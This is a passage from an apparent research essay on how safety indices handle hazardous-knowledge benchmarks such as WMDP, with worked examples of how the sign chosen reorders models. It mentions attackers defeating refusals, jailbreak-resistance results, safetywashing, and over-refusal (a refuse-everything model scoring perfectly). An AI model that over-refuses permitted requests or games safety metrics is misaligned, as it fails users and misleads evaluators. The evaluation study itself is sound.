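The last section's check for a sign error, raising one model's accuracy and recomputing the result, cannot be applied to this index because it has no formula. The evidence sheets include some capability results, such as Claude Opus 4.7's 96% score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. One reviewer might take that score as a sign of thorough testing and another as a sign of danger, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

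Reviewers also have to keep track of score direction themselves. Higher is better on HELM Safety and lower is better on the Risk Index, though both tables are part of the same domain. The directions are labeled, but someone could write a script that ignores the labels, divides the Risk Index by 100 and averages it with HELM Safety. Mistral Large, which is last on both, would get (0.67 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.68. Claude Opus 4.7, which is first on the Risk Index and third on HELM Safety, would get (0.96 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.65. With the Risk Index inverted, the scores are 0.49 for Mistral and 0.81 for Claude.

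### Knowledge counted upward on purpose

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index. The index combines results from biology tests into one number per model, and a higher number means more capability. SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress from the research group Epoch AI. This method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests than it would in a plain average.

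Counting hazard knowledge upward is correct here because the index is presented as a measure of capability. In his talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai says his team's main goal is "to measure biosecurity-relevant capabilities in frontier models". A rising line on the SecureBio dashboard means that models can do more, which some people will see as progress and others as a warning. The sign would be wrong if someone copied the index into a table of safety metrics without reversing its direction.

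When SecureBio tested a pre-release model on two sets of biology questions, it found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in those sets. Both did better on the questions they answered than their raw scores suggested, so SecureBio also compared models on "refusal-corrected" performance.

Which score to use depends on what the index is meant to measure. A model that would get 60% of the questions right but refuses half of them at random has a raw score of 30% and a corrected score of 60%. The corrected score is better for an index of capability, and also for an index of danger if safeguards fail, since an attacker who defeats the refusals gets the full 60%. For an index of danger to the public from a service with safeguards in place, the raw score is closer to what ordinary users would get.

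SecureBio reports safeguards separately, through a test called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats both too much and too little refusal as faults. A model that refuses every doubtful request may frustrate students and hinder doctors, while one that answers everyone may give dangerous knowledge to the wrong person.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open models, also keeps the two measurements separate. It uses WMDP accuracy to measure dangerous capabilities and a separate set of harmful requests to measure compliance. To keep refusals from affecting the knowledge score, the software reads each answer from the model's probabilities, as Li and colleagues did. Concordia AI's Risk Index, by contrast, combines knowledge and safeguards in one score.

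### A safety score that inverts knowledge

LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluation software, inverts hazard knowledge in its *Harmful Knowledge* test, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four-option multiple-choice questions. The company reports both raw accuracy and a "safety score". Its concern is that a model may keep dangerous knowledge even if it declines to share it, and that different prompts or further fine-tuning could bring that knowledge out. Inverting accuracy is appropriate here because the score is meant to reflect danger when safeguards fail.

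The safety score is 1 at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, and falls to 0 at both 0% and 100%. LatticeFlow gives several points in between, and they fit two straight lines. For accuracy a,

safety score = a / 0.25 if a is at most 0.25

safety score = (1 − a) / 0.75 if a is above 0.25

Above chance, this is the same as correcting for guessing and then inverting.

Below chance accuracy, the sign flips, and a model that answers fewer questions correctly gets a lower safety score. LatticeFlow reasons that a model can't do much worse than guessing unless it knows the right answers and avoids them. That makes sense if the model always picks one of the four options, but LatticeFlow also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and a model can refuse without knowing the right answer.

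LatticeFlow's documentation gives a single refusal as an example of a safe response and scores it 1.0, but under the formula, a model that refused every question would have zero accuracy and a safety score of 0. A model that knows 85% of the answers but refuses 70% of the questions at random would answer 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% of all the questions correctly. Its safety score would be 0.99, which is almost perfect, even though it has the kind of hidden knowledge the test is supposed to find.

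The LatticeFlow score has the right direction for most models, but the way it scores refusals is its weak point. Reading the answer from the model's probabilities, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* does, would fix much of this. The score is a single test rather than a composite index, and anyone adding it to one should leave its sign unchanged because LatticeFlow has already inverted it. The WMDP data in *Safetywashing* is also already inverted and needs the same care.

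### Leaderboards that rank the most knowledgeable model first

Websites that list benchmark results usually put the highest score at the top. LLM Stats does this for WMDP, which it describes as a measure of a model's capacity to help malicious actors make weapons. It lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking as the model that "leads" the leaderboard, with 84.0%. The leaderboard has only one model, and xAI reported the score itself. LLM Stats files WMDP under safety as well as biology, chemistry and healthcare, so a visitor browsing the safety category could easily mistake the highest-scoring model for the safest.

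Price Per Token, a site that compares model prices, ranks 18 models on WMDP from highest to lowest score. It describes the test as a "benchmark testing knowledge safety boundaries" and lists 86.8 as the "Best Score". That label may be fair for someone choosing a model for approved biology research, but 86.8 is the worst score in the table if the concern is misuse.

The last model in the Price Per Token list scored 6.7%, while every other model scored at least 58%. Guessing should give about 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the low score. The model may have refused most of the questions, or the software may have failed to read its answers. Inverting the scores to make a safety ranking would put this model first, at 0.933. LatticeFlow's formula would give it about 0.27, which at least shows that something is wrong, but neither number is a good estimate of what the model knows.

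A single-benchmark table sorted highest first can't contain a sign error as the last section defined it, because it only orders results and doesn't combine them into a composite index. But these tables are a likely source of numbers for people who build composites, and words like "leads" and "best" suggest that higher scores are better, which is the wrong direction for a safety index.

Other public records don't indicate whether a higher score is better or worse. *AVID-2025-R0004* (Raj, 2025), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, reports that GPT-4o mini got 76.7% on the WMDP biology questions and files the result under both "Performance" and "Physical Safety". A newcomer to WMDP would have trouble telling whether the entry is meant to record high performance or high physical risk.

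Categories in evaluation software can also mislead. Inspect Evals now labels WMDP "Safeguards", although the test measures what a model knows, not the safeguards around that knowledge. A builder who averaged the scores of all the tests under that label could end up adding WMDP accuracy to refusal rates.

### Direction fields in evaluation software

Many researchers run benchmarks with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free program that handles the prompting and scoring. Each test has a settings file, and the file can state whether a higher result is better. A copy of the harness on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, includes the settings for MMLU, the general knowledge test:

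| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| metric | acc (accuracy) |
| aggregation | mean |
| higher_is_better | true |

For MMLU, "true" is the right value. WMDP has the same format, so a developer who used the MMLU file as a template for WMDP would carry the value over. It would still be strictly correct, because a model that gets more WMDP questions right has done better on the test. But the field describes success at the task, and a safety index must also account for whether that success is good or bad for safety.

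The harness documentation reinforces the habit of using the type of metric to decide whether higher or lower scores are better. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* lists the main metrics and notes "lower is better" beside perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text, but it gives no such note for accuracy. This works as long as every accuracy score measures something desirable.

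Now imagine a script that builds a safety index from these results. For each score x, it reads the direction field and computes

s = x if higher_is_better is true

s = 1 − x if higher_is_better is false

and then averages the values of s. Suppose it gets Raj's 0.767 for WMDP biology, with the field set to true, and a refusal rate of 0.90. The index is (0.767 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.83. If the index is supposed to measure danger from misuse, the knowledge score should have been inverted, which gives 0.57.

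The error also penalizes safety work. If the developer used unlearning to cut WMDP accuracy to 0.30 and kept the refusal rate the same, the script's index would fall from 0.83 to 0.60, so removing dangerous knowledge would appear to make the model less safe. An index with the right sign would rise from 0.57 to 0.80.

Some scripts don't account for whether a higher score is better. Nous Research's *Evaluating Llms Harness* includes a short program that collects results into one table, using each test's accuracy if there is one and its exact-match score otherwise. The example table covers MMLU, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. Higher is better on all of them, so the program works for these tests. Someone who added WMDP would get another column of numbers between 0 and 1, with nothing in the table to show that a higher score there means more hazardous knowledge.

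An index builder can instead store each score's direction according to what the score is for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a dataset that combines harmful requests with harmless ones like those in OR-Bench-Hard. A model gets a 1 for refusing a harmful request or for answering a harmless one. The same behavior earns opposite scores because the lab decided what each group of prompts was for before it coded the results. A builder can likewise set WMDP's direction in the safety index and ignore the one in the test's settings.

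### No confirmed sign error

No safety or trustworthiness average has been confirmed to have documents showing that hazard knowledge should count against a model, given the average's purpose, but that its formula counts it in the model's favor. SecureBio's index gives higher scores for more knowledge, but it doesn't claim to measure safety. LLM Stats and Price Per Token publish misleading rankings, but they don't average WMDP into a safety score.

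*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, includes a WMDP row beside refusal scores in its table of safety results. The values, from 24.0 to 40.2, could be either raw or inverted accuracies. If they are raw, some of the models did about as well as guessing. If they are inverted, the models answered between 59.8% and 76.0% of the questions correctly, which would be unremarkable for recent models. A WMDP row in a safety table isn't evidence that anyone added it to an average with the wrong sign.

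The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the error is rare. Few public safety indices include a hazard-knowledge test, so outsiders have had few chances to spot a sign error. Companies also compare models in private spreadsheets and internal dashboards, where a mistake would probably never become public.

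## How the choice of sign reorders models

Counting a hazard-knowledge score in the wrong direction changes a model's index unless the score is exactly 0.5, but it doesn't always change the order of the models. Whether two models swap places depends on the score's weight, the gap between the models on that score, and the gap between them on the rest of the index.

### The three formulas

Let p be a model's mean protective score, h its hazard-knowledge score and w the weight on h, all between 0 and 1. The rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to p. A builder can leave the hazard score out, invert it or add it as it stands:

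Omitted: I = p

Inverted: I = (1 − w)p + w(1 − h)

Added: I = (1 − w)p + wh

Subtracting the inverted index from the added one gives wh − w(1 − h), which simplifies to w(2h − 1). With w = 0.2 and h = 0.85, a model scores 0.14 higher if the builder adds its hazard score instead of inverting it. The difference is zero at h = 0.5 and negative below that. Recent models mostly score well above 0.5 on WMDP, so forgetting to invert will usually make every model look safer, and those with the highest WMDP scores will gain the most.

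To see when the order changes, take two models and write Δp and Δh for the first model's scores minus the second's. The gap between their indices is (1 − w)Δp − wΔh with inversion and (1 − w)Δp + wΔh with addition. The models swap places if one gap is positive and the other negative, which means that the product of the two gaps is below zero. The product is (1 − w)²Δp² − w²Δh², so the models swap exactly when

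w|Δh| > (1 − w)|Δp|

In other words, the weighted difference in hazard knowledge has to be larger than the weighted difference in protection.

The same condition shows when omission disagrees with inversion or addition. If it fails, the hazard score has too little effect to reverse the order set by p, and all three conventions usually agree, though one gives a tie when the two sides of the condition are equal. If it holds and the models differ in p, exactly one of the other two conventions disagrees with omission. Inversion disagrees when the better-protected model also scores higher on hazard knowledge, because the penalty for that knowledge outweighs the model's lead in p. Addition disagrees when the better-protected model scores lower on hazard knowledge.

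### Four invented models

These four models are invented. The hazard score has a weight of w = 0.2, as it would in an equally weighted average of four protective metrics and one hazard-knowledge test.

| Model | p | h | Omitted | Inverted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.860 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
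| D | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.664 | 0.784 |

Omitting the hazard-knowledge score ranks the models A, B, C, D. Inverting it gives C, B, A, D, and adding it gives A, B, D, C. Model C, which has the lowest score, ranks first when the score is inverted and last when it is added, even though only a fifth of the index changes sign.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

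τ = (same − opposite) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The four models form six pairs. Inversion and addition order two of the pairs the same way (A over D and B over D) and the other four in opposite ways, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

The same four pairs satisfy the swap condition. With w = 0.2, two models swap if their gap in p is less than a quarter of their gap in h. B and C narrowly meet this condition, because their protective scores differ by 0.06 and a quarter of their hazard gap is 0.0625. B and D narrowly fail it, because their protective scores differ by 0.08 and a quarter of their hazard gap is also 0.0625.

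### How other metrics dilute the effect

The hazard score loses influence as a builder adds more protective metrics. If an index gives n metrics equal weight and one of them is the hazard score, then w = 1/n, and two models swap only if |Δp| is less than |Δh|/(n − 1). For two models whose hazard scores differ by 0.30, the limits are as follows:

| Metrics in the index | Weight on h | Models swap if their mean protective scores differ by less than |
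|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

With ten metrics, a sign error can't lift a model above one with clearly better protective scores. But the models at the top of a ranking, where people look most, often have similar protective scores, and several could easily be within 0.033 of each other.

Dilution also makes the error harder for the builder to notice. In an index of two metrics, a strange model at the top of the ranking might prompt someone to check the formula. With 20 metrics, the ranking will look reasonable because most of it is right.

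The more total weight the hazard scores carry, the less the other metrics dilute a sign error. If a builder combines separate biology, chemistry and cybersecurity accuracies with seven protective metrics, all equally weighted, hazard knowledge makes up 30% of the index, and three sign errors in the same direction add up.

### How rescaling changes the effect

The formulas above take p and h as they come. Builders often rescale them first, which can strengthen or weaken the effect of the sign without changing the stated weights. In the invented example, the amount of reordering between inversion and addition depends heavily on the method:

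| Scaling | Pairs that swap, out of 6 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −0.33 |
| Hazard score corrected for guessing | 5 | −0.67 |
| Both scores min-max scaled | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both scores standardized | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both scores replaced by ranks | 0 | 1.00 |

Correcting for guessing makes every gap in h a third larger, so the score affects the index more. In the example, B and D now swap as well, because addition gives D 0.771 and B 0.768. Adding and inverting now give the same result at a raw accuracy of 62.5% instead of 50%.

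Min-max scaling makes the protective scores dominate the index here. The four protective scores span only 0.12, while the hazard scores span 0.55, so stretching both to run from 0 to 1 multiplies gaps in protection by about 8.3 and gaps in hazard by only 1.8. With the hazard scores inverted, the models then rank A, B, C, D.

That result depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the builder adds a fifth model, E, with p = 0.30 and h = 0.60. The protective scores now span 0.60, so the gaps between the first four shrink to a fifth of their previous size. Under inversion, the ranking becomes C, B, A, D, E. C has moved from third place to first because a poorly protected model was added, even though A and C themselves have not changed.

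Standardizing subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. To invert a standardized score, the builder changes its sign, since there is no maximum of 1 to subtract it from. The models then swap if

w|Δh|/σ_h > (1 − w)|Δp|/σ_p

where σ_h and σ_p are the two standard deviations. Adding the score now helps models that know more than the group's average and hurts those that know less, so models with 80% accuracy would lose points in a group that averages 85%. This method also depends on the group.

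An average of ranks ignores the size of the gaps between scores. With w = 0.2, two models that are one place apart in protection swap only if they are at least five places apart in hazard knowledge, which requires at least six models. The sign therefore doesn't change the order of the four invented models, although it may well matter in a longer table. Ranks also turn trivial differences into whole places. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the WMDP biology questions and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%, and a rank average would treat them as one place apart.

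### When models bunch together

If every model in a comparison has the same hazard score c, inverting the score adds w(1 − c) to every index and leaving it uninverted adds wc, so neither choice changes the order. The sign therefore affects the order less as models approach the top of a test, because their scores can differ less.

On the WMDP biology questions, three of the four models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* already score close together, between 83.2% and 86.4%. If hazard scores have a weight of 0.2 and are not rescaled, the choice of sign can reorder the highest and lowest of these three only if their protective scores are within 0.008 of each other. If the builder min-max scales the three hazard scores but not the protective scores, that limit rises to 0.25, so a sign error that had almost no effect on the ranking can matter again.

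The bunching of scores is what matters, and it can occur well below 100%. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores for 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons. The scores range from 48.3% to 61%, and the top five are within one point of one another. The same models vary much more in how often they refuse the high-risk requests in BioTIER. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while the other ten each refused 35.9% or less.

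The three models with the highest refusal rates would rank above the other ten whether an index with equal weights added, inverted or omitted these pathogen knowledge scores. Each of the three leads all of the other ten by at least 25.4 points on refusals, and no two models differ by more than 12.7 points on knowledge.

Chemistry leaves more room for reordering because WMDP chemistry scores in the same report span 19.6 points, from 58.6% to 78.2%. With a weight of 0.2, that range could overturn a difference of up to 0.049 in protective scores. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that WMDP chemistry scores rose only slightly over a year, so this test may take longer to saturate.

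When models' hazard scores are bunched together, a sign error has little effect on their ranking but still shifts their index values. If every model scores 0.86 on the hazard test and w is 0.2, adding the score itself instead of the inverted score (1 − 0.86) raises every index by 0.144. The ranking stays the same, but models may now pass a safety threshold that they should fail.

### A real table from 2025

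*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports both hazard accuracies and refusal rates for the same 18 models. It has 21 entries because three models were tested both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering. The evaluation ended on July 10, 2025, so all the models are more than a year old. The series has no newer biology table, because *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), version 1.5 of the report, covers five other risk areas.

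The laboratory's biology safety score is the unweighted average of four numbers. Two are inverted accuracies, one on the WMDP biology questions and one on a test of whether given proteins are toxic. The other two are refusal rates, one on a set of openly dangerous questions and one on SOSBench, whose 600 biology prompts describe more elaborate misuse. The laboratory plots this score against general capability.

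In the notation above, p is the mean of the two refusal rates, h is the mean of the two accuracies, and w is 0.5. We calculated the index values and ranks below from the laboratory's published percentages. The table shows eight of the 21 entries, with each one's rank among all 21 in brackets.

| Model | p | h | Omitted | Inverted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 (1) | 0.53 (3) | 0.90 (1) |
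| Claude 4 Sonnet, no thinking | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 (2) | 0.57 (2) | 0.84 (3) |
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 (3) | 0.49 (5) | 0.88 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 (4) | 0.64 (1) | 0.73 (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 (9) | 0.40 (10) | 0.77 (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.53 (11) | 0.34 (15) | 0.70 (10) |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 (12) | 0.45 (9) | 0.57 (16) |
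| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 (17) | 0.35 (12) | 0.54 (21) |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks first when the hazard-knowledge score is inverted, which is the laboratory's own convention, and ninth when it is added. The model refuses at almost the same rate as o4-mini but scores far lower on hazard knowledge. Across all 21 entries, 38 of the 210 pairs change order between the two conventions, for a Kendall's tau of 0.64. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B without thinking, are involved in 24 of those changes.

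The rankings agree more closely than in the invented example, even though the hazard scores have a much larger weight. Mean refusal rates range from 27% to 93%, so many pairs of models are too far apart for the hazard scores to reverse their order.

Most of the reordering comes from the protein test, where accuracies range from 47.1% to 91.0%, compared with 71.6% to 87.7% for WMDP biology. If WMDP is the only hazard score and each of the three remaining metrics gets a third of the weight, only ten pairs swap, and tau rises to 0.90. Llama 3.1 8B still falls from first with inversion to fourth with addition, because it has the lowest WMDP score in the table.

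Inversion itself can rank a model as safer when its thinking is turned off, even though anyone who has the weights can turn it back on. Qwen3 8B got 84.7% on the protein test with thinking on and 47.1% with it off, while its WMDP score barely changed. Inversion ranks the model 17th with thinking and ninth without, and about two-thirds of the difference in its index comes from the hazard scores. Because both entries are the same model, an index of how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed should use the higher accuracy for both.

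The sign also affects which models trigger a warning. The laboratory suggests 55% as an early-warning line for hazardous biological knowledge, combining human expert accuracy on WMDP with preliminary targets for the other three metrics. It cautions that the line is only a rough reference. With inversion, two of the 21 entries score above 55%, but adding the accuracies instead would put 19 above it.

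In chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first under all three conventions. The laboratory's chemistry score gives even more weight to hazard knowledge, since it combines three accuracies with two refusal rates. But Llama 3.1 8B refused 87% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 65% for the next-best model, o4-mini, and the difference in knowledge is too small to overturn that lead.

### A table whose direction is unclear

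*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) ranks 14 models on nine tests of severe risks, including WMDP and tests of deception and manipulation. It describes every number in the table as a "safety rate", where higher means safer behavior, and the overall score is the plain average of the nine. The models were released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and December 2025 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash).

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they inverted WMDP accuracy. The documentation for AI45Lab's *DeepSafe*, the software behind the table, calls WMDP a "safety measurement" without specifying whether a higher score is safer. Some of the values look like raw accuracies. For example, if GPT-4o's 66.9 were an inverted score, the model would have answered only 33.1% of the questions correctly, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured 85.5% for GPT-4o in biology and 69.9% in chemistry.

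Other values are hard to explain either way. Kimi K2 Thinking has 93.2, which would be a remarkably high accuracy on WMDP, but if the column is inverted, the model got 6.8% right, far below chance. DeepSeek-R1 has 54.4, much lower than the accuracies of 86.3% and 78.9% that the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported for biology and chemistry. Refusals or answers the software couldn't read could have affected some of the scores. The table is a suspected case of a sign error, but the published information isn't enough to confirm it.

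If the WMDP column contains raw accuracies, the published ranking adds them with weight w = 1/9. By this reference's own calculations, Kimi K2 Thinking falls from first to fourth if WMDP is omitted and to eighth if it is inverted. GPT-4o ranks first in both cases. Inverting WMDP swaps the order of 17 of the 91 model pairs, which gives a tau of 0.63 with the published ranking.

Inverting a column with a weight of one-ninth can move a model seven places because the published overall scores are close together. Kimi K2 Thinking leads the eighth-placed model by 5.7 points, and inverting WMDP would lower its score by 9.6. If the column is already inverted, however, the published ranking has the right sign for an index of danger, and reversing the column would invert the scores twice.

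## Why correlations cannot settle the sign, and which checks can

When a table doesn't state whether a higher hazard-knowledge score means safer or less safe, as in the DeepSight ranking, a reader may try to infer the direction from correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from +1 if they rise together perfectly to −1 if one always falls as the other rises. A positive correlation between WMDP and the other metrics in a safety suite seems to suggest that they share a direction, and a negative one seems to suggest that someone got the direction wrong.

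This reasoning is unreliable for hazard knowledge because a more capable model usually knows more about everything, including weapons, and also does better on many tests classified as safety tests. The correlation may therefore show only that the other metrics rise with capability too, which does not establish whether weapons knowledge makes a model more dangerous.

### Hazard knowledge rises with general capability

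The best-known figures come from Ren and colleagues, who in 2024 compared safety benchmarks with general capability across 26 chat models. They standardized the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, and then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. A model's capability score is its value on that combination. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

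Next, they oriented every safety metric so that a higher score meant more safety, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman's correlation compares the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. They did the same with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could estimate it. These are some of the results:

| Metric, with higher meaning safer | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
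|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (knowledge of moral norms) | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Resistance to GCG, an automated search for attack text | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Resistance to jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Resistance to TAP, in which another LLM writes the attacks | −42.8 | −22.5 |
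| WMDP chemistry, inverted | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, inverted | −86.0 | −85.7 |
| WMDP biology, inverted | −87.5 | −91.1 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. WMDP's correlation with general capability was larger in absolute value.

The minus signs in the last three rows come from the inversion. Ranking models by 1 − h gives the same list as ranking them by h, but upside down, so

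ρ(1 − h, capability) = −ρ(h, capability)

If Ren and colleagues had used raw accuracy, they would have reported a correlation of +87.5% for biology from the same models and answers. In their data, hazardous knowledge rises with capability. They decided that this knowledge counts against safety before they computed anything, and they don't argue the point. For most topics, the paper lists arguments for and against before presenting the data, but it skips the list for WMDP because the topic is about restricting specific capabilities.

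The paper concludes that WMDP is not prone to "safetywashing", its term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. This holds only if the score is inverted. Larger models usually have lower inverted WMDP scores, so a developer can't present a larger model's result as a safety gain. If a safety index uses raw accuracy instead, the larger model scores higher because it knows more about weapons, and WMDP becomes one of the easiest metrics to use for safetywashing.

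The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. The correlation could be weaker among recent models whose WMDP scores are within a few points of one another, because small differences then decide the ranks. I still expect it to have the same sign across a wide range of models, since general capability includes knowledge of virology and chemistry.

### How the wrong sign can look right

People who build indices often check whether their metrics fit together. The OECD handbook, which the organization wrote jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes Cronbach's alpha as the most common estimate of this internal consistency. For Q metrics x₁ to x_Q whose sum is x₀,

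α = Q/(Q − 1) · (1 − Σ var(x_j) / var(x₀))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the metrics rise and fall together, their sum varies much more than they do separately, and α is close to 1. If they are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, and α is 0. The handbook cites 0.7 as an acceptable level, though it notes that some researchers accept 0.6 and others want 0.8.

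Suppose an index contains two standardized metrics, raw WMDP accuracy and a safety test that mostly tracks capability, and that they have a correlation of 0.875. (This borrows the size of the biology figure above. That figure is a rank correlation, and alpha uses the ordinary kind, so the example is only an illustration.) Each metric has a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.875 = 3.75, which gives

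α = 2 × (1 − 2/3.75) = 0.93

Now suppose the builder inverts WMDP, as an index of danger from misuse requires. The correlation becomes −0.875 and the variance of the sum drops to 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.875 = 0.25, so

α = 2 × (1 − 2/0.25) = −14

Reversing WMDP in response to a value of −14 would introduce a sign error, even though many analysts would take that value to mean that someone had scored one of the metrics backward.

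The effect is less dramatic in a larger suite but still strong. Suppose there are four safety tests that track capability, plus WMDP, and that every pair of the five has a correlation of 0.7 when WMDP is raw:

| Treatment of WMDP | Variance of the sum | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 12.4 | 0.90 |
| Added | 19.0 | 0.92 |
| Inverted | 7.8 | 0.45 |

Anyone choosing the treatment with the highest alpha would add the raw score. Inverting it lowers alpha to well below even the most lenient threshold. Real suites can come close to this example, since Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

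The Technology Achievement Index, a country index in the OECD handbook, has a milder version of the same problem. It combines eight indicators, including patents, schooling and technology exports, and its alpha across 23 countries is 0.70. The handbook suggests recomputing alpha with each indicator deleted in turn, and deleting exports raises it to 0.77. Exports correlate at −0.108 with the total of the other indicators, and the handbook concludes that they don't measure the same construct as the rest.

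The handbook's figures imply that counting technology exports against a country would raise alpha from 0.70 to about 0.74. The handbook doesn't suggest doing this, and it would be odd to treat sales of technology abroad as a sign of technological weakness. Alpha would rise because the reversed column agrees better with the others, regardless of what the column measures.

PCA can cancel the builder's choice of sign. Some builders use it to set the weights of an index, taking the first component as the overall score. If they invert the hazard score before the analysis, its weight on the component also changes sign, so each model's overall score stays the same. In a suite dominated by capability, hazard knowledge will therefore raise the overall score even if the builder inverted the hazard score.

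The OECD handbook warns that correlations "do not necessarily represent the real influence" of an indicator on the thing the index measures. For example, in an index of how ready businesses are for electronic commerce, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, which might suggest that the index counts the same thing twice. The handbook says the builder shouldn't decide this from statistics alone but also has to consider what each indicator means, and the same advice applies to choosing an indicator's sign.

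### A consistent scale of strictness

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* provides evidence from safety tests. None of the study's eight benchmarks measures hazard knowledge, so its evidence applies to WMDP only by analogy.

Item response theory comes from human testing. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question with its own properties. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version in which the probability that a model gives the rewarded response is

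P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger from weaker models. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the prompt has a 50% chance. The analyst has to decide which response earns a 1 before fitting the formula, so "ability" means ability at whatever the benchmark rewards.

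The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for underlying factors in the results of the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One of the three was refusal strictness, with two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests, at the other.

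The two refusal tests correlate at 0.89, but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, so the mean of the three correlations is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a refusal earns the point, makes all three correlations positive and raises their mean to 0.78. Cronbach's alpha, calculated from the same correlations, rises from −0.87 to 0.91.

The reversal also makes the combined score easier to estimate from a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly set aside a quarter of the models, chose 25 prompts adaptively for each of those models, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full tests. The reversal raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.79 to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 prompts drawn at random, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their methods for choosing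 prompts could provide.

By every statistical measure here, the reversed scale is better. Three imagined models show what it measures:

| Imagined model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Judges every request correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

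With the reversal, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score and beats one that makes no mistakes. This is fine for a scale of strictness, but in an index of good judgment about requests, the reversed test has the wrong sign, even though reversing it raised the index's consistency.

A short test can reproduce the reversed scale so well because the three benchmarks are now largely redundant. This helps anyone who wants to measure strictness quickly, but it doesn't show that strictness is desirable.

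Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately, and they don't propose the reversed scale as a measure of safety. They recommend reporting separate abilities when benchmarks disagree. They also advise builders to check that the parts of a composite point in consistent directions before trying to estimate it efficiently. This is good advice if "consistent" means consistent with the purpose of the index, but it can produce a sign error if a builder takes it to mean that all the correlations must be positive.

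In the same study, a test of harmful requests in unusual literary styles had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. Few people would respond by counting truthful answers against a model. The correlation suggests that models good at one of these things were often bad at the other, and reversing one test's scores to get a tidier scale would hide that useful information.

### When correlations are informative

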